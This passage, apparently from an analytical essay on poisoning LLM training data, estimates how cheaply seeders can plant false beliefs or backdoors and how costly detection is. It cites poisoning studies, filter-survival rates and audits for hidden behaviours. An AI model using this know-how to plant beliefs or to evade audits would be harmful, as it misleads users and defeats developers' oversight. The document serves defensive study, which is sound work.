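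A separate control used a teacher without a hidden behavior. Under the same system prompt, its student appeared to confess to 12 of the 14 behaviors at most 1.5% of the time. It appeared to confess to the other two, promoting itself and encouraging emotional attachment, 16.5% of the time, because the prompt pressed it to name a secret goal and it sometimes made one up. The student did this even without distillation, so pressing a model for secrets can be enough to cause false alarms.

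The method did much worse with teachers trained with KTO. Their students confessed only 7% of the time, perhaps because the teachers no longer clearly represented their own behavior. Students based on a smaller Llama model confessed 18% of the time, less often than the original teachers. The researchers therefore suggest using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student.

That suggestion is hard to apply to seeded content because an earlier version made from the same pretrained model was already trained on the seeded pages, so a developer can't treat it as a clean student. The method also works by weakening concealment, and a model that believes the Dunmarrow recall happened isn't concealing anything. It would probably help most with a seeded persona that includes a tendency to hide itself.

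### Rare triggers, small shifts and false alarms

Some limits on detection come from arithmetic and apply to any auditing tool. The numbers in this part are illustrative. Suppose that a trigger appears in one of every million prompts, and that a developer tests its model on 100,000 random prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

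Suppose a seeded belief affects a model's answers only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, and one in a million prompts contains it. A test of 100,000 randomly chosen prompts would miss the behavior about 90% of the time. The developer would need about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Yet a service that handles a billion prompts a day would encounter the trigger about 1,000 times daily.

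Developers are much more likely to find a seeded belief if they choose prompts deliberately. If one in 200 Estonian questions about tap water concerns Kuldoja, a sample of 600 such questions has a 95% chance of including at least one about Kuldoja. But developers would need a reason to look at Estonian questions about tap water.

A small change in preference is difficult to detect even when every prompt is relevant. Suppose that a normal model recommends Dunmarrow over a similar competitor in 50% of answers, and seeding has changed this to 55% in favor of the competitor. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

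$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.4975}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 0.50 and 0.55. Using 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). Detecting a shift of 10 percentage points would take only about 385 answers from each model.

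The formula assumes that the developer has an otherwise similar model that never saw the seeded text. In practice, the developer would probably have to use an older model or a competitor's, which could differ for many reasons unrelated to seeding. Checking 1,000 pairs of companies this way would take about 3.1 million answers and produce around 50 false alarms even if nobody had seeded anything.

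False alarms matter most when seeded claims are rare among the candidates. Suppose that a developer collects 10,000 suspicious claims, of which 1% are truly seeded. Its test catches 80% of seeded claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 seeded claims and 495 of the 9,900 others, so the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 14\%.$$

A second test with the same error rates would raise this to about 72%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two grading models that had both learned the Dunmarrow story would make the same mistake about it. A check against the safety regulator's records would be much more independent.

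A developer that wants to correct its model can partly avoid this problem, because it only needs to know that a claim is false, not whether someone planted it. Some of the 495 false alarms may be honest errors that are also worth correcting. The origin of a claim matters more when the developer wants to find the seeder's other claims.

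## What seeding and countering cost each side

Premise 5 is that finding targets takes more resources than planting them. Ross Anderson made an argument of the same form about computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that an attacker needs only one flaw in a system while the defender has to find them all, so even an attacker with far fewer resources can win.

### One flaw against all of them

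Anderson supposes that Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and has 1,000 hours a year to look for bugs. Brian, whose job is to stop Paddy, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year. A tester who works for $H$ hours finds any given bug with probability

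$$1 - e^{-H/10^9}.$$

In a year, Paddy therefore finds about one bug, and Brian, who does 10,000 times as much testing, finds about 10,000. The chance that Brian's bugs include Paddy's is only about 1%. (Anderson's essay gives 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance of a match, but these figures don't follow from its assumptions. The corrected figures make the argument stronger.)

Seeders have a similar advantage, since they know which claims they planted and the developer has to search for them. But Paddy can take control of a whole computer with one bug, whereas a seeded belief about Dunmarrow's pumps affects only answers that involve Dunmarrow. If Brian finds half the bugs in Windows, Paddy still has 500,000 to choose from, while a developer that corrects half of the seeded beliefs removes roughly half of the harm. Anderson's argument applies much better to backdoors in command-line agents,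 because a single backdoor could give an attacker control of a machine.

Paddy also looks for flaws that already exist and can test them on another copy of Windows, while seeders have to create their flaws and can't test them until the developer releases the model.

Other differences favor the seeder. A bug often makes a program visibly misbehave, but a false recall reads like any other business fact. Windows 2000 was a finished product, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on the balance between attack and defense in computer security, points out that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. Enough testing can therefore find nearly all of them. With Anderson's numbers, Brian would know 95% of the bugs after 3 billion hours. But the web keeps changing, so every new corpus can bring new seeded claims.

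### A simple model of the costs

Suppose that seeders plant $K$ beliefs at a cost of $s$ each, and that a share $q$ of these take hold in the model. The developer checks $N$ candidate claims at a cost of $a$ each. It finds a share $p$ of the beliefs that took hold and corrects each of them at a cost of $f$. The seeders then pay $sK$, the developer pays

$$aN + fpqK,$$

and $Kq(1-p)$ seeded beliefs remain.

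For illustration, let $K = 100$, $s = \$500$, $q = 0.2$, $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, $a = \$0.05$, $p = 0.5$ and $f = \$2{,}000$. The table shows the costs if the developer checks each claim once, and if it has to check each claim in 1,000 contexts, such as different languages, topics and kinds of task, because a seeded belief might appear in only one of them.

| | One check per claim | 1,000 contexts per claim |
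|---|---|---|
| Seeders' total cost | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Beliefs that take hold | 20 | 20 |
| Developer's cost of checking | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Developer's cost of correcting | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Beliefs that remain | 10 | 10 |

If the developer checks each claim once, the two sides pay similar amounts. If it has to check each claim in 1,000 contexts, it pays about 1,000 times as much as the seeders for the same result. Corrections cost $20,000 in both cases, so making them free would barely reduce the larger bill. The imbalance comes from the cost of searching and is greatest for conditional content.

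Checking a sample of the contexts saves money but finds much less. If the developer tried each claim in 10 randomly chosen contexts, checking would cost $500,000. If a belief appeared in only one of the 1,000 contexts, the sample would have a 1% chance of including that context. Methods that remove a behavior without requiring the developer to know its trigger would reduce the cost, because the developer would have fewer contexts to search.

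The cost of searching does not depend on how many seeded beliefs there are. If the developer checks each claim once, each additional belief costs the seeders $500 and the developer an average of $200. If seeders plant 10 beliefs, they pay $5,000 and the developer pays $52,000. If they plant 1,000, they pay $500,000 and the developer pays $250,000. The two sides' costs are equal at about 167 beliefs, or about 167,000 if the developer checks each claim in 1,000 contexts.

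Premise 5 is therefore most plausible when seeded beliefs are few or conditional, and it can be false when seeding is common and the beliefs show in every context. Having many seeders is more harmful, but the developer can cover all of them with a single search, whether or not they know of each other.

### What it costs to plant a belief

Seeded text costs almost nothing to write. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* reports that researchers at New York University generated 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation for $5. When they replaced 0.001% of a training set of 100 billion tokens with these articles, harmful content in the resulting model's output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

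That estimate assumes the amount of poison must grow in proportion to the corpus. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption with the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues used. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a typical 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text.

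Seeding a belief may take more than 250 documents. The trigger in this experiment appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text taught the model a different response to it. A false claim usually appears in a corpus that also contains true claims contradicting it. *Layer of Truth* calls this poisoning by repetition, in which false statements don't have to make up most of the data but must appear often enough to pull the model away from what it has already learned. The trigger also only had to produce gibberish, which is a single, simple response, while a belief has to influence buying guides, risk assessments and many other kinds of answer. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a belief, even in concentrated finetuning.

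The count of 250 also comes from models that had not been post-trained. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 2,500 poisoned documents affected only 1.4% of triggered prompts after clean post-training, and a strong effect required far more text.

A claim such as the Dunmarrow recall, however, has almost nothing to compete with, so it might need fewer documents than a claim about a famous company. None of these experiments measured how many documents it takes to plant an isolated, obscure fact in pretraining.

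Writing more documents adds little to the cost. At the prices in the vaccine study, writing 10,000 articles would cost $25. Most of the $500 in the model would therefore go toward getting the text onto pages that crawlers visit and keeping it there.

Poisoning training data is sometimes cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. The attack works because the content at a web address can change between when someone compiles a dataset and when a developer downloads it. They notified the datasets' maintainers and recommended several inexpensive defenses.

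### How much planted text reaches a model

The share of beliefs that take hold, $q$, depends partly on how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated how much survives when the text is planted in comments on public web pages. They replaced existing comments on archived Common Crawl pages with their own, without posting anything on live sites, and put the pages through the same text extraction and filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3's training data.

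| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At this rate, a seeder would have to try to plant about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

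The estimate may overstate what seeders can do. It counts every page with comments as open to them, but in another, larger sample only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. A page with one or two planted sentences probably teaches a model much less than a page written entirely to seed a belief.

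Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed almost all the strange strings that many backdoors rely on. A trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and a burst of random characters in 1.2%, but a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects well against crude backdoors but does little to stop plausible claims.

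Getting seeded text into the training corpus doesn't guarantee a lasting belief, because finetuning can remove most of its effect. In one experiment, researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, when this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the preference for the favored company rose by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary supervised finetuning. When it made up 0.001%, the rise was 11.2 points before finetuning and 2.3 after.

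Those figures are for poison written as a dialogue with labeled speakers. Removing the labels, which made the text look more like an ordinary comment, reduced the effect in the largest model from 18.2 points to −0.3. The researchers tested only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of two or three points may be noise. For a mild preference between famous brands, then, $q$ may be close to zero in a model of any useful size. It could be much higher for a backdoor, or for a fact that no post-training data mentions.

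DFRLab measured how much of a real campaign had reached Common Crawl. In November 2024 the archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000, a small number next to the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl. The site was growing even faster than its archived portion.

The 40,000 pages cover many different stories, so comparing their total with the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor is misleading. If the pages were divided equally among 1,000 claims, each claim would have 40. DFRLab expects the material to skew future models but could not test this, because the model it examined had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

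The lab's other cases suggest that success is partly luck. Articles on the websites linked to Chinese public relations firms reached the archive as empty pages, but paid press releases on the same sites loaded differently, and the model reproduced one of them almost word for word. A seeder's attempts also tend to succeed or fail together, because a filter that catches one copy of a template probably catches most of the others. The number that get through can therefore vary more than it would if 190,000 attempts each had an independent 0.13% chance, in which case it would almost always be close to 250.

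### What it costs to check a model's claims

A developer can have its model list what it believes. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. They asked the model for facts about one person, then for facts about everything named in the answers, and so on for ten rounds. This took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees, and produced 100 million claims about 6.1 million people, places and things. Nobody has to decide in advance which subjects to ask about, so the method could in principle turn up claims about a small pump maker.

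The million claims in the cost model are therefore only 1% of what a developer could extract. Listing them costs about a hundredth of a cent each, and most of the expense is in checking them. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) cites a 2018 estimate that a database entry costs $2 when people curate it and 1 cent when software extracts it. Building a database is a different task from checking claims, but these figures give a sense of the range. Checking a million claims would cost $10,000 at 1 cent each and $2 million at $2 each. Checking all 100 million at the assumed 5 cents each would cost $5 million.

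The cost model also leaves out the difficulty of finding the seeded beliefs among the other false claims in the extraction. Of 1,000 random claims checked against the web, 19.5% were false, while a manual check of 100 claims found 14%. Some of these were probably guesses that the language model made because it had to answer. At the 19.5% rate, a million claims would include about 195,000 false ones, with the 20 seeded beliefs among them.

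If the developer found half of all these falsehoods and corrected each at $2,000, it would pay about $195 million, far more than it spent on searching. But nearly all of those errors were there before anyone seeded anything, and the developer doesn't have to correct them one at a time. Slocum and colleagues spent between $16 and $80 to generate 40,000 documents for a claim, so most of the $2,000 would pay for people to establish the truth and test the result. The developer's main difficulty is deciding which of the 195,000 errors deserve that work, which is another form of search.

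Conditional beliefs make listing a model's beliefs more expensive. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes an earlier extraction from GPT-4o-mini that consisted of one run, in English, from one starting point and with the randomness in the model's answers turned off. A list made this way would contain the correct English answer about Kuldoja's tap water but miss the false Estonian one. Repeating the GPT-4.1 extraction in 1,000 contexts would cost about $14 million, not including the cost of checking the claims.

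### What favors developers

Seeders mostly work without feedback and don't know which pages a developer will crawl or how it will filter them. Graf and colleagues tested whether better information would help. They had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds and told it which earlier attempts had passed the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Even so, developers who publish their data and tools are easier to study, so they may be easier to target.

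The repetition needed to seed a belief also makes the campaign easier to detect. Getting hundreds of pages into the corpus means putting similar text on many unrelated sites, and developers can look for that pattern without knowing whether the claim is false. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments with suspicion. A developer could also strip comments from every page. Anderson mentions a similar solution for Brian, a new compiler that removes half of the critical bugs at once because they are all of one type. Developers can take these measures before pretraining, which lowers $q$ without any post-training.

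Conspicuous falsehoods are the easiest to catch. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that tries to feed false information to AI systems. One coordinated effort led DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries to tell people that President Trump had died of rabies in June 2026, though they no longer seem to do so. The error came from retrieval, and discovering it didn't require checking a huge number of claims. Reddit told AdNews that it uses language models to detect coordinated fake behavior, and that recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. It took no action against the group because it regards it as satire.

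One discovery can also lead to others, which greatly changes the cost model's results. Suppose five seeders each plant 20 beliefs, of which 4 take hold, and finding any one of a seeder's beliefs lets the developer trace the rest. With $p = 0.5$, the chance that all 4 escape is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, so an average of 1.25 beliefs remain across all five seeders. If 100 unconnected seeders plant one belief each, an average of 10 remain. Diffuse seeders therefore have an advantage because nothing links them, and a group that coordinates on a public forum loses much of it.

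Developers can share the false claims they find. If ten developers split the search, each would pay $5,000 for the first case in the table. Each would still have to test its own model, but testing for known claims is cheap even when they are conditional. At 5 cents per check, testing 1,000 known false claims in 1,000 contexts each would cost $50,000, while testing a million unknown ones in as many contexts each would cost $50 million.

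Automated checks should also become cheaper as models do. The same trend makes seeded text cheaper to write, but seeders have little left to save at a quarter of a cent per article. If checks became 100 times cheaper, searching 1,000 contexts would cost $500,000, still ten times what the seeders paid.

A developer may also reasonably decide not to look. Let $h$ be the harm that one uncorrected belief does, in dollars. Searching is worth its cost only if

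$$h > f + \frac{aN}{pqK}.$$

With the figures above, this comes to $7,000 per belief when each claim needs one check, and about $5 million when each needs 1,000. Leaving many planted claims alone would cost a developer far less than either amount. For example, a reader's comment on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a writer who got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to describe the writer as very good at eating hot dogs. A false warning about drinking water or a medicine might well justify the more expensive search, and developers can start with such subjects.

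Some protections don't require searching for what seeders have planted. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the idea that defenders must eliminate every flaw, and points to measures that limit what an attacker gains from one, such as isolating parts of a system from each other and detecting and responding to break-ins. Hu and colleagues recommend similar measures for agents, including screening commands before they run, restricting what an agent may do, and asking a person to approve risky steps. The effort these measures take doesn't depend on $N$. They offer much less protection against a false sentence in a buying guide, which involves no dangerous command.

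### What favors seeders

Seeded text can stay online for years at little cost, while the developer has to search every new model. If the developer releases five models trained on fresh corpora, its searches cost $250,000 with one check per claim and $250 million with 1,000 checks per claim, while the seeders may have paid their $50,000 only once. The developer can reuse its corrections and retest known claims for almost nothing, but a new model may come to believe a claim that the previous one didn't, after crawlers have collected more copies of it.

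The same pages can also enter many developers' corpora. A large company might be able to afford repeated searches, but a small one that trains a model for a language with few speakers probably can't. Seeders also need less text to dominate a subject in such languages.

After a model is released, it costs the seeders far less than the developer to learn which claims worked. They know their own 100 claims and the contexts in which each should appear, so they can test all of them for about $5, at 5 cents each. They can then publish more text for the claims that failed, but each new attempt has to wait for the next model.

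Finally, the party that could pay for the search is often not the one harmed by the belief. Anderson describes this problem in cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, banks in the United States had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security. If a model steers farmers away from Dunmarrow's pumps, the manufacturer loses the sales and the developer loses almost nothing. Even if the false recall did $100,000 of damage, well above the $7,000 at which a search pays for itself, the developer would have little financial reason to look for it.
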